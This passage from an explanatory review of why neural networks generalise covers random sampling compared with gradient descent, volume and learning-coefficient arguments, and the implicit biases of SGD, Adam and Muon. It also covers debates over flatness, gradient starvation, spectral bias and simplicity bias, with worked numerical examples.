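The third step keeps the walk from spending nearly all its time at the most common pairs of accuracies, because each visit to a pair raises its estimate and makes the next visit less likely. If one pair has 1,000 times as many settings as another, the walk will visit the two equally often only when the first pair's estimate is 1,000 times as high. Equal visits therefore mean that the estimates are in the right proportions. This lets the walk measure kinds of networks that are far too rare to find by guessing.

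Pakman and colleagues restricted the walk to networks with at most five training errors and to a limited range of test accuracies. They also split this range among several walkers, which periodically exchanged positions. Even so, the longest run took almost four weeks. For comparison, they trained the same networks with a version of gradient descent adapted to binary weights. These are the results for the base network on MNIST:

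| Training images | Accuracy of a typical fitting network | Accuracy after gradient descent | Lead of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

With more data, the fitting networks' test accuracies also clustered more tightly around the most common value. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the search matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

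The trend has exceptions. In a deeper network on MNIST, the lead fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. Whether the advantage shrinks also depends on the measure. With 30 images, gradient descent in the base network made 58% as many errors as a typical fitting network. With 600 images it made 46% as many, so by that measure its advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the advantage shrank by either measure. Gradient descent led in every comparison, by at least 5.4 points.

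In five of Pakman and colleagues' six comparisons, typical solutions that fit the training data were more accurate in the wider network, whereas Peleg and Hein found that width had almost no effect. Pakman and colleagues attribute the difference to the particular networks and datasets.

The amount of data probably does not explain the whole disagreement. Yang and colleagues found that high-volume states did well with 250 MNIST images, yet Pakman and colleagues found that gradient descent still did much better than random sampling with 300. The two studies also used different networks and different tests of whether a network fits the training data. Pakman and colleagues required correct labels on the training images, while Yang and colleagues required a low loss, which favours networks that are right by a wide margin. Mingard and colleagues' use of squared error has the same effect. Some of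 the disagreement may therefore be about which settings belong in the sample, but not all of it, because Peleg and Hein found that SGD did better even among networks with similar losses after their correction for scale.

No experiment has settled this question for networks of practical size. Binary weights make the counting easier but differ from the continuous weights of ordinary networks, and 600 images is a very small training set by modern standards. With millions of images, gradient descent's lead might vanish or level off well above zero.

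### What theory predicts for width and depth

Theorists can study guessing without having to carry it out. Madhow and Wang proved that it generalises if a much smaller network could explain the data. Suppose this small network has width $w$ and depth $d$, and the learner picks at random among the fitting settings of a ReLU network with width $W$ and depth $D$. With $n$ training cases, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the learner's error rate is at most about

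$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

The proof places the small network inside the large one. It gives the extra units biases (constants added to their inputs) negative enough that ReLU always sets their outputs to zero. The weights on the connections leaving these units have no effect and can take any value, like the free bits in the ten-bit string. This gives the small network's function a large volume. Earlier proofs of this kind covered deep networks only if the weights came from a finite list of values. With continuous weights, an exact copy of the small network would have zero volume, so Madhow and Wang also had to show that the copy's weights can vary slightly without changing the outputs much.

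The guarantee needs a lot of data. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside one of width 100 and depth 10, $wdWD$ is 30,000, so the bound is uninformative until there are more than about 30,000 cases. The bound also loosens as the large network gets wider, though this does not show that the true error increases.

In some models, random sampling does worse than gradient descent. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network that produces a table of numbers by multiplying several tables of parameters together. The task is to recover a whole table from partial information. For example, if the first row is 2, 4 and the second row starts with 3, the simplest pattern makes the missing number 6, because each row is then a multiple of the other. The paper proves that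 random sampling gets worse as the parameter tables get wider, until it does no better than chance, while gradient descent can still succeed. It also proves that random sampling improves as more tables are multiplied together.

When very wide random tables are multiplied, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms. These sums behave almost independently, so a guesser who knows three of the entries learns almost nothing about the fourth. Multiplying many random tables of fixed width has the opposite effect, because one pattern comes to dominate the product and its rows become nearly multiples of one another. Guessing is then more likely to produce the simple tables that the task requires.

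This is consistent with Mingard and colleagues' success with infinitely wide networks on images. A wide random network tends to give similar outputs to similar images, so a correct label for one digit helps predict the labels of digits that look like it. The entries of a table don't resemble each other in a way that a wide network can use. Whether volume favours good solutions therefore depends on the data as well as the network's shape.

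### Fit against local volume

Guess and check treats fitting as all or nothing. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes a Bayesian learner for which a setting can fit more or less well. The theory measures how quickly the volume around a solution shrinks as the learner demands a better fit. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's, then for small $\epsilon$, and leaving out logarithmic factors,

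$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient. For example, a model might have a single parameter $w$, with its best solution at $w = 0$. If the loss rises as $w^2$, the values of $w$ whose loss is within 0.0001 of the best run from −0.01 to 0.01, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss rises as $w^4$, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, a range ten times as wide, and $\lambda$ is 1/4. In a model where every parameter matters separately, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks have many redundant parameters, which can make $\lambda$ much smaller.

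With $n$ training cases, the probability that the learner gives to a region of parameter space is roughly proportional to $e^{-F}$, where

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

and $L$ is the lowest average loss per case in that region, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The first term penalises poor fit and the second penalises small local volume. The first grows faster, so the learner's preference can change as data accumulate.

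For example, suppose one region has a learning coefficient of 2 and another has a coefficient of 10, but the second fits better by 0.01 per case. With 1,000 cases, the first region's worse fit raises its $F$ by 10 relative to the second, while its larger local volume lowers it by 8 × ln 1,000, or about 55. The first region is therefore much more probable under the posterior. With 10,000 cases, the two effects are 100 and about 74, so the second region is more probable. The two regions are equally probable at about 7,100 cases. If both regions fit perfectly, the first term is zero for both, and the region with the smaller coefficient keeps its advantage however much data arrives. These formulas describe a learner that samples from the Bayesian posterior, and gradient descent need not follow them.

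Local volume could also explain how gradient descent finds networks that generalise better than a typical network that fits the training data. The volume hypothesis concerns the total volume of each type of solution, but a large total can be scattered in isolated fragments that a search rarely reaches. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes such a case in the binary perceptron, a one-layer model whose weights are +1 or −1. Some of its solutions form large, dense clusters. These solutions are rare compared with the total number, but search algorithms can reach them, and they generalise significantly better than typical ones.

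The local entropy of a setting is the logarithm of the number or volume of solutions within a given distance of it. *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020) found that local entropy predicts generalisation well in shallow networks and modern deep ones. Pakman and colleagues' networks also had binary weights, and gradient descent consistently found unusually good solutions in them. Dense clusters of solutions might explain this, but the researchers counted settings only by their accuracies and did not measure how many other solutions lay nearby.

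## Which fitting solution does gradient descent prefer?

If gradient descent finds better solutions than random draws do, its steps must favour some fitting solutions over others. Nobody can calculate in advance which ones they will favour in a large network, but the calculation is often possible for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. The result depends on the starting point, the loss and the kind of step the search takes.

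### Two weights and one training case

A linear model with two weights outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. If its only training case has input (1, 2) and correct output 5, the weights that fit form the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. For the new input (1, 0), the output is $w_1$. The line includes every possible value of $w_1$, so the training case does not restrict this output.

Suppose gradient descent starts at (0, 0), where the output is 5 too low. The slope of the squared error for each weight is twice the error times that weight's input, so the slopes are −10 and −20. Subtracting 0.05 times each slope moves the weights to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and so on towards (1, 2). The second weight always changes twice as much as the first because its input is twice as large. Gradient descent can therefore reach only points of the form (*c*, 2*c*), and (1, 2) is the only one of these on the line of solutions.

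If the weights start at (3, 0), they change in the same proportion and end at (3.4, 0.8). Other kinds of step lead to different solutions from (0, 0). A search that uses only the signs of the slopes changes both weights by equal amounts and ends at (5/3, 5/3). A search that changes only the weight with the steepest slope ends at (0, 2.5).

| Search | Final weights | Output for (1, 0) | What the solution minimises |
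|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 | Straight-line distance from (0, 0) |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.4 | Straight-line distance from (3, 0) |
| Equal-sized steps from (0, 0) | (5/3, 5/3) | 1.67 | The larger of the two weights |
| Most useful weight only, from (0, 0) | (0, 2.5) | 0 | The sum of the two weights, ignoring signs |

Each quantity in the last column is a norm, a measure of the size of a list of numbers. The straight-line distance is the Euclidean norm, and the size of the largest entry is the max norm. Gradient descent from zero finds the fitting solution with the smallest Euclidean norm.

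This holds for any number of weights and cases, as long as the model is linear and can fit the data. The slopes for each case are a multiple of that case's input, so every update lies in the span of the data, which is the set of all sums of multiples of the training inputs. The difference between gradient descent's solution and any other fitting solution changes no training output. It is therefore at right angles to every training input, and so to the straight line from the start to gradient descent's solution. By Pythagoras' theorem, the other solution is further from the start. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that neither the step size nor the choice of cases at each step of SGD affects this result, provided the search converges to a solution that fits.

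The same argument shows that gradient descent never changes the output for an input at right angles to all the training inputs. For the input (2, −1), the output stays at 0 if the search started at (0, 0) and at 6 if it started at (3, 0).

In this model, gradient descent moves every start to the nearest point on the line. If each starting weight comes from the same bell curve centred on zero, the results have exactly the distribution that a random sampler would get by keeping only the draws that fit. Equal-sized steps from the same starts give a different distribution, with an average output for (1, 0) of 1.67 compared with the random sampler's 1. Very wide networks train approximately like linear models, which may partly explain why Mingard and colleagues found such close agreement between SGD and random sampling.

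Gunasekar and colleagues show that, for the squared error, not every kind of step leads to the smallest solution in a matching norm, as the table might suggest. In an example with three weights and two training cases, they used steps based on a norm between the Euclidean norm and the sum of sizes. The final solution depended on the step size, and even with infinitely small steps it was not the smallest in that norm.

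### The widest margin

Classification is different because the usual losses have no lowest point. Suppose that (1, 2) is now labelled "yes", and the model answers "yes" when its output is positive. The logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-\text{output}})$, keeps falling as the output rises, so the weights grow without limit, but only their ratio affects the answers. From (3, 0), gradient descent passes through points such as (4, 2) and later (103, 200). The effect of the starting point fades as the ratio approaches 1:2, the same ratio as from (0, 0).

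A dataset is linearly separable if some setting of a linear model classifies every training case correctly. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for almost all such datasets, gradient descent with small enough steps approaches one particular direction:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{w_t}{\|w_t\|_2} = \arg\max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1}\ \min_n\ y_n\,(w\cdot x_n)$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of weights after $t$ steps, $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the Euclidean norm, and $y_n$ is +1 or −1 depending on the label of case $n$. The right-hand side maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary between the two classes to the nearest training case. Gradient descent therefore ends up with the boundary that has the largest margin.

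This happens because cases that the model already classifies confidently barely affect the slope, as with Peleg and Hein's large starting weights. Almost the whole update comes from the cases nearest the boundary, and it pushes the boundary away from them until others are equally near. Convergence is slow because the weights grow only as the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling their size requires squaring the number of steps.

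For this kind of loss, the link between steps and norms is much more reliable. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that a search that always takes the steepest step under some norm maximises the margin measured in that norm, wherever it starts. After training on the single case (1, 2), gradient descent gives weights in the ratio 1:2, equal-sized steps in every weight give 1:1, and changing only the most useful weight gives 0:1. For the new input (3, −2), the outputs have the signs of 3 − 4, 3 − 2 and −2, so only the model trained with equal-sized steps outputs "yes".

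### Adam, Muon and very small constants

Engineers rarely train large models with plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual choice for many years, divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's slopes. This makes its steps roughly equal in size, so theory predicts a preference for a wide max-norm margin. But practical versions add a small constant, ε, to avoid dividing by zero. Once the slopes have shrunk far below ε, Adam divides every update by nearly the same number and behaves like gradient descent, so in the long run it maximises the Euclidean margin instead.

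*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) calculates how long this takes. If the step size falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to $(\ln 1/\varepsilon)^2$. For the common setting $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, this expression is about 340. At that point the classifier still has nearly the widest max-norm margin. Approaching the widest Euclidean margin takes a number of steps that grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, and $1/\varepsilon$ is 100 million at this setting. This late change can improve or worsen accuracy on new data, depending on the data. A theorem about the limit of training may therefore be correct but describe a solution that no practical training run reaches.

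Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, treats each layer's weights as a matrix, or table of numbers. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, whose strengths are called singular values. Muon gives every pattern in an update the same strength, much as equal-sized steps change every weight by the same amount. If the input (1, 2) is replaced by a matrix with 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, gradient descent from zero finds diagonal weights in the ratio 1:2, while an idealised Muon finds 1:1.

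Practical Muon only approximates this equalising step, and it has a small constant of its own. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proved that on separable data these details eventually lead it to the same margin as gradient descent. The reason is the same as for Adam. Language models never get near this limit, because no setting of the weights predicts human text perfectly and the slopes do not vanish.

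SGD prefers the Euclidean margin whatever the size of the batch, the group of cases used for one step. But Adam can lose its max-norm preference when batches are small, according to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025). *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the margin results from linear models to a class of networks in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. It covers Adam without the constant and with a step size that shrinks over time.

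### Low rank

The way a model stores its weights can change which solution gradient descent finds, even when the model can express the same functions. The earlier table has 2 and 4 in its first row and 3 at the start of its second. If the model has one parameter per entry and starts at zero, gradient descent leaves the missing entry at 0, because that entry doesn't affect the loss. With matrix factorisation, if both parameter tables start very close to zero, gradient descent instead fills in a number very close to 6, the value that completes the simple pattern.

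The rank of a matrix is the number of patterns with non-zero strength, so a low-rank matrix is simple in that it combines few of them. For example, a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one row has rank 1. Researchers agree that gradient descent on factorised models tends towards low rank, but they have disputed why.

Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, if the initial weights and the steps are both extremely small. Solutions with a small nuclear norm often have low rank. Later work proved the conjecture under an additional assumption about the data. A rival explanation is that gradient descent raises the rank incrementally. In a factorised model, each pattern grows at a rate that depends on its current size, so when the initial weights are tiny, the strongest pattern grows first. *To Use or not to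 Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes gradient descent this way.

The two explanations predict different values for the missing entry in the small table. If $x$ is that entry, the square of the nuclear norm is $29 + x^2 + 2\,|2x - 12|$. This is smallest when $x$ is 2, where it equals 49, compared with 65 when $x$ is 6. Minimising the nuclear norm would therefore fill in 2. Gradient descent from a tiny start goes to 6 instead, because a single pattern can fit all three known entries and no second pattern has time to grow. The stepwise explanation is therefore correct, at least for this table.

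Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) showed that for classification losses, the connection with the nuclear norm no longer requires starting weights near zero or tiny steps, although their proof assumes that the weights and the gradients both settle into fixed directions.

### Comparing optimisers on networks

Muon does not learn patterns one at a time. Dragutinović and colleagues proved that a simplified version learns them all at once in linear networks and in a simplified form of attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different tokens. They then looked for tasks where learning this way would be a disadvantage.

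One network had seven sources of input and seven destinations for output. Each source represented the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the task was always to turn a number into the same fixed pattern. Training used only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination. SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted these perfectly, but only the SGD network gave the right outputs for the other 35. The layer shared by all the combinations had a rank of about 4 after SGD, matching the four numbers, and a much higher effective rank after Muon.

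In another test, a small transformer learned to count round a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. When trained with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2, which were not in its training, almost as well as in steps of 2. When trained with the full version of Muon, it performed poorly on steps of −2.

Dragutinović and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits with one extra pixel whose position revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit for longer than Muon did and reached higher accuracy on images without the pixel. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because SGD then concentrated on the pixel, the stronger feature.

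*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached a conclusion more favourable to Muon on larger and more natural tasks. The researchers trained image networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and small GPT-2 language models on web text. The networks trained with Muon had the best average results on corrupted photographs and on text with typing errors. When the researchers froze the image networks and trained only a new final layer for other tasks, such as recognising flowers or cars, Muon matched or beat Adam and SGD in all eight comparisons.

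Muon's internal features were also more varied. In the image transformer, their average effective rank was 6.88, compared with 3.39 for SGD and 1.86 for Adam. This variety probably helps with photographs, where many features are useful, and hurts in tasks designed around one compact rule. In these experiments, Ruan and colleagues gave each optimiser the same training budget rather than stopping at the same training loss. Muon learns faster, so some of its advantage may come from being further along in training.

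Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, separated these two effects by comparing training runs at equal training loss. This removed most of the effect of the learning rate, which scales each step. They also varied an exponent that gradually turns SGD with momentum into Adam, and this changed how the updates were divided among the weights even at equal loss. In an image classifier, moving towards Adam lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the hardest ones.

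Other comparisons suggest that optimisers find different kinds of solution. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that networks trained with Adam learn richer features, while those trained with SGD rely on the simplest feature that works. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) finds that, on financial data, the choice of optimiser can determine which function a network learns even when test losses are statistically indistinguishable.

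### Step size, noise and flatness

A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Many researchers have proposed that SGD favours flat solutions and that flat solutions generalise better, which would explain why SGD generalises well.

Near a minimum, the slope for a single parameter is about $h$ times its distance from the minimum, where $h$ is the curvature. A step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies that distance by $1 - \eta h$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 5, the distance halves at every step. With a curvature of 30, the parameter jumps to the other side and ends up twice as far away. Gradient descent can settle only where $\eta h$ is less than 2, so a larger learning rate limits it to flatter minima. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) reviews theoretical results that build on this idea.

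Noise may have a similar effect, because different batches pull the parameters in different directions. These pulls are strong even near the bottom of a sharp valley, so they can move the parameters out of it, but they are weak in a flat valley. Larger batches average out the noise, which should make sharp solutions more common.

*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026), a small study by a single researcher, found that the largest curvature differed by a factor of 11.8 between small-batch and large-batch training, and that small batches gave a test error 1.61 percentage points lower. But batch size also affects the number of updates. One pass through 50,000 images takes 500 updates with batches of 100, but only ten with batches of 5,000. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* cites work arguing that the number of updates and an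 early period of large steps can be central to closing the accuracy gap. The correlation between batch size and accuracy therefore does not show that noise or flatness is the cause.

The usual argument for the second part is based on simplicity. A parameter that can vary by 0.1 without harm takes about seven fewer bits to write down than one that can vary by only 0.001. A flat solution therefore has a short description, like the behaviours that left many bits free in the ten-bit string. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) traces this argument to work by Geoffrey Hinton, Sepp Hochreiter and others in the 1990s. Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber warned even then that flatness alone is not enough, and that a solution should be equally flat for each parameter.

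### The rescaling objection

The simplest version of this argument fails for a model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. The model's output is $a \times b \times$ input, and its only training case has input 1 and correct output 1. The settings $a = 1, b = 1$ and $a = 10, b = 0.1$ both fit, and both give the function "output = input". The largest curvature of the squared error is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second, so with a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent can settle at the first but not the second. The learning rate therefore affects which setting gradient descent can reach and stay at, but it cannot affect generalisation here, because both settings give the same function.

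ReLU networks can also be rescaled without changing the function they compute, for example by multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten. In 2017, Dinh and colleagues used this to show that one can change a solution's sharpness almost at will while the network's behaviour stays the same. Flatness in itself therefore can't be what makes a function generalise. It may still predict generalisation among the solutions that training normally reaches, or a measure unaffected by rescaling might work better.

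Such measures are difficult to get right. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examined an estimate of "relative flatness", which takes the scale of the last layer into account. Most classifiers turn a score for each class into a probability, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding the same numbers to every row of the last layer's weights therefore doesn't change the predictions, but it can make the estimate arbitrarily large.

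In 2025, Han and colleagues added the same estimate to the training loss to test whether flatness causes generalisation. In 45 paired tests, Opazo started with networks that computed the same function but had different last-layer weights. When this shift was exaggerated, the estimate made their functions diverge. A corrected estimate, which first subtracts the average row, kept the functions together. The original intervention therefore changes more than flatness, so its results cannot establish that flatness is the cause.

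### Does flatness cause generalisation?

Flat solutions can generalise badly even when the definition of flatness is undisputed. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) studied smooth convex problems, whose losses are bowl-shaped, possibly with a flat bottom. Under their strict definition, a solution is flat only if the training loss is exactly zero everywhere within some distance of it. They constructed a problem in which one flat solution does badly on new cases, while a sharp solution generalises as well as possible.

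They also tested methods designed to find flat solutions. Sharpness-aware gradient descent finds the nearby parameter setting with the highest loss and uses the gradient there to update the parameters. For some search distances, it reaches a flat solution that generalises badly on problems where ordinary gradient descent does well. SAM, a widely used version that needs less computation, can converge to a sharp solution. These are worst-case constructions, so they do not contradict the many experiments in which SAM has improved image classifiers, but they show that its success needs some explanation beyond flatness.

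Experimental results are also mixed. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) cites work from 2020 that found a strong correlation between flatness and good generalisation in most cases. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) cites experiments in which the correlation was negative, and suggests that flat solutions may not generalise well when data are scarce.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argue in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* that sharp solutions can be good ones because some functions need more precise parameters than others. In artificial classification tasks, a tighter boundary between the classes made the solution sharper even when the model generalised perfectly. If the right function needs precise parameters, a search restricted to flat solutions will miss it. This also matters for evolution strategies, because scoring noisy copies of a model directly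 rewards robustness to small parameter changes.

### No single hidden penalty

Engineers often add a penalty to the loss, called a regulariser, to discourage solutions they do not want. Small norms, wide margins, low rank and flatness all suggest that gradient descent may behave as if its loss already contained such a penalty, and may generalise well because of it. In *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on convex problems, where theory already guarantees that SGD generalises.

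Their first counterexample has two weights. The loss is zero along the half-line of points (*α*, 1) with *α* ≥ 0, so the solution nearest to the start at (0, 0) is (0, 1). Away from the half-line, the loss rises in a skewed way:

1. At first the slope pushes the weights up and to the right.
2. Once they are far enough to the right, the slope points straight up.
3. With very small steps, gradient descent ends at about (0.19, 1).

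The search therefore does not find the nearest solution, even though the problem is smooth and convex. The minimum-norm result for linear models does not apply because it requires every update to stay in the span of the data.

In a second problem, the loss is a symmetrical valley around the whole line of points (*α*, 1), and gradient descent goes straight to (0, 1). This point, the first problem's end point (0.19, 1), and all the points between them have zero loss in both problems. If the same hidden penalty decided both outcomes, (0, 1) and (0.19, 1) would both have the lowest penalty on the segment between them. A strongly convex penalty, such as the square of the Euclidean norm, has only one lowest point on any segment, so no such penalty can explain both results. Dauber and colleagues extended the proof to almost any fixed penalty by adjusting the length of the half-line and rotating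 the problem.

Even if the penalty can differ from problem to problem, it does not explain why SGD succeeds on a constructed problem with about as many weights as training cases, or more. In this problem, chance decides the direction of many separate steps, so SGD can reach very different solutions that fit equally well. A strongly convex penalty again fails, because it has only one minimum and cannot match all these outcomes. A looser penalty can rate them all equally, but it then accepts so many solutions that, in general, an arbitrary one could fit the training cases and fail on new ones.

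SGD may still have preferences despite these counterexamples. Dauber and colleagues accept that almost any algorithm has some bias on a given problem, and the results on linear models remain true. The argument about large sets also fails when there are far more training cases than weights, because keeping the weights within a fixed distance of zero is then enough to guarantee generalisation. The counterexamples are not neural networks, but if no single penalty explains SGD on simple convex problems, there is little reason to expect one to do so for networks. Dauber and colleagues note that SGD is stable in their examples, which means replacing one training case changes the result only slightly. Stability limits how much a learner can overfit, and it depends on how the search responds to its data rather than on which solutions it favours.

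## How do small steps and the order of learning shape the result?

Gradient descent takes small steps based on the local slope, so it can miss an excellent solution if nothing near the current parameters leads towards it. The order of learning also matters, since whatever a model learns first changes the slopes that guide its later learning.

### The faster feature takes the credit

Suppose a training set contains two kinds of case. In one, the two features are 3 and 1 and the right output is 1. In the other, they are −3 and −1 and the right output is −1. Either feature alone is enough to produce the right outputs, with a weight of 1/3 on the first or 1 on the second.

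A linear model that starts with both weights at zero ends with weights of 0.3 and 0.1. Each weight changes in proportion to its feature, so the first feature ends up supplying 90% of the output. Without the first feature, the second weight would have risen to 1. It stops at 0.1 because the same error drives both weights, and the first weight's faster growth removes most of that error.

The imbalance grows when the model has layers, because each step mostly strengthens the connections that already affect the output. In a simple two-layer network, a product of two parameters, *a* × *b*, replaces each weight, and the slope for each parameter is proportional to the other. If both are zero, neither ever changes, however useful the feature would be. If all four parameters start at 0.01 and the steps are very small, the pair for the larger feature grows first, as the strongest pattern does in matrix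 factorisation. The smaller feature ends up with only 0.15% of the output.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect in classifiers. In one experiment, the researchers brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats, and the network learned to use brightness alone.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows that a slight change in the data can lead a network to ignore a feature it would otherwise use. A network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow straight gap between the crescents. Networks trained on the shifted points used only the horizontal coordinate, and their boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, Adam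 and several standard regularisers did not restore the curve. The paper also proves that, in an approximately linear network with two interacting features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

### How an update on one case changes the others

The neural tangent kernel measures how an update on one case affects the output on another. For a model $f$ with parameters $\theta_i$ and two inputs $x$ and $x'$, it is

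$$K(x,x') = \sum_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_i}$$

A small step on $x'$ changes the output on $x$ in proportion to the kernel $K(x,x')$ and to the error on $x'$. In a linear model, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs' features. The earlier training case (1, 2) has a kernel value of 5 with itself, 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (2, −1), so the first step of gradient descent from zero raised their outputs by 2.5, 0.5 and 0.

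With several training cases, the updates can reinforce or cancel one another. Take two similar inputs, each with a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.8 with the other, whose right outputs are 3 and 1. Raising both outputs together has a strength of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, because each case helps the other. Raising one while lowering the other has a strength of only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. These strengths are the kernel's eigenvalues. Each belongs to a pattern of errors that shrinks during training without changing its shape. *Towards the Spectral bias Alleviation by Normalizations in Coordinate Networks* (2024) gives the standard approximation for the share of a pattern's error that remains after $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$:

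$$e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If both outputs start at 0, then by the time $\eta t$ reaches 1 they are about 1.85 and 1.49. The model has learned most of the average but little of the difference, which takes nine times as many steps to learn equally well.

Ordinary networks usually have high kernel values for similar inputs. When the target function varies slowly, neighbouring inputs need similar corrections, which add up, whereas rapid variation requires opposite corrections, which nearly cancel. Networks therefore tend to learn low frequencies (slow variation) before high ones, which is called spectral bias. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) proved this for sufficiently wide networks whose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. Lower frequencies also needed fewer training examples and less width. *Spectral methods* (2026) notes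 that two groups first observed the bias at about the same time by tracking frequencies during training, and that the kernel explains it only in certain situations. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the bias should be stronger with smooth activation functions, small learning rates and SGD-based optimisers.

Language models also learn simple statistics first. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Between about steps 16 and 256, the models went from giving every token the same probability to matching how often each token occurs, regardless of context. They began to use context only after that. This fits the kernel explanation, since training cases with very different contexts all push the model towards the same overall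 frequencies. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), transformers trained on an artificial grammar learned broad categories before the finer ones inside them, so early in training they predicted sequences that never occurred in their data.

### Fixed and changing kernels

If the kernel stays fixed and the loss is the squared error, the order of learning has little lasting effect. The model learns patterns with large eigenvalues first, but it learns the rest too if training continues for long enough. Stopping early leaves the model with a simpler function than the one that fits the data.

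A linear model's kernel never changes during training, and a very wide network's kernel barely changes because each parameter moves so little. Training such a network only changes how much it uses the features its random starting weights already provide.

Training can also change the features themselves. In the model with two parameters per feature, the kernel includes a factor of $a^2 + b^2$ for each feature. Both factors start at 0.0002 and end at about 0.67 for the larger feature and 0.003 for the smaller one, so the model becomes far more responsive to the feature it learned first. An early lead can therefore affect the final solution as well as the route to it. Practical networks seem to combine the two kinds of training. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a fixed kernel approximates SGD well, but only after a chaotic early phase.

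### Ignoring an equally good feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested how strongly networks prefer simple features, using images that joined handwritten digits to colour photographs. Every image in one class showed a zero and a car, and every image in the other showed a one and a truck. Four standard image networks classified these images perfectly. When the researchers swapped the photographs at random, the networks' outputs hardly changed, but when they swapped the digits, performance fell to chance. The photographs were not too difficult to learn, since one of the networks told the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

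The networks kept this preference even when it made them less accurate. In an artificial dataset, a simple feature could predict the label 95% of the time, while each of many complex features could predict it every time. The label alternated between "yes" and "no" across seven bands of each complex feature's values. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy on new cases. When the simple feature was included, they ignored all the complex ones and reached about 95%, even after the researchers had searched for the best learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay.

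Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to separate simple features from complex ones more sharply than most real datasets do. Later work made the result more general. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously defined features and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that the bias can harm some groups in a dataset even when the groups are the same size and there is no obvious shortcut. The harm can arise simply because one group's cases are more complex for the network than another's.

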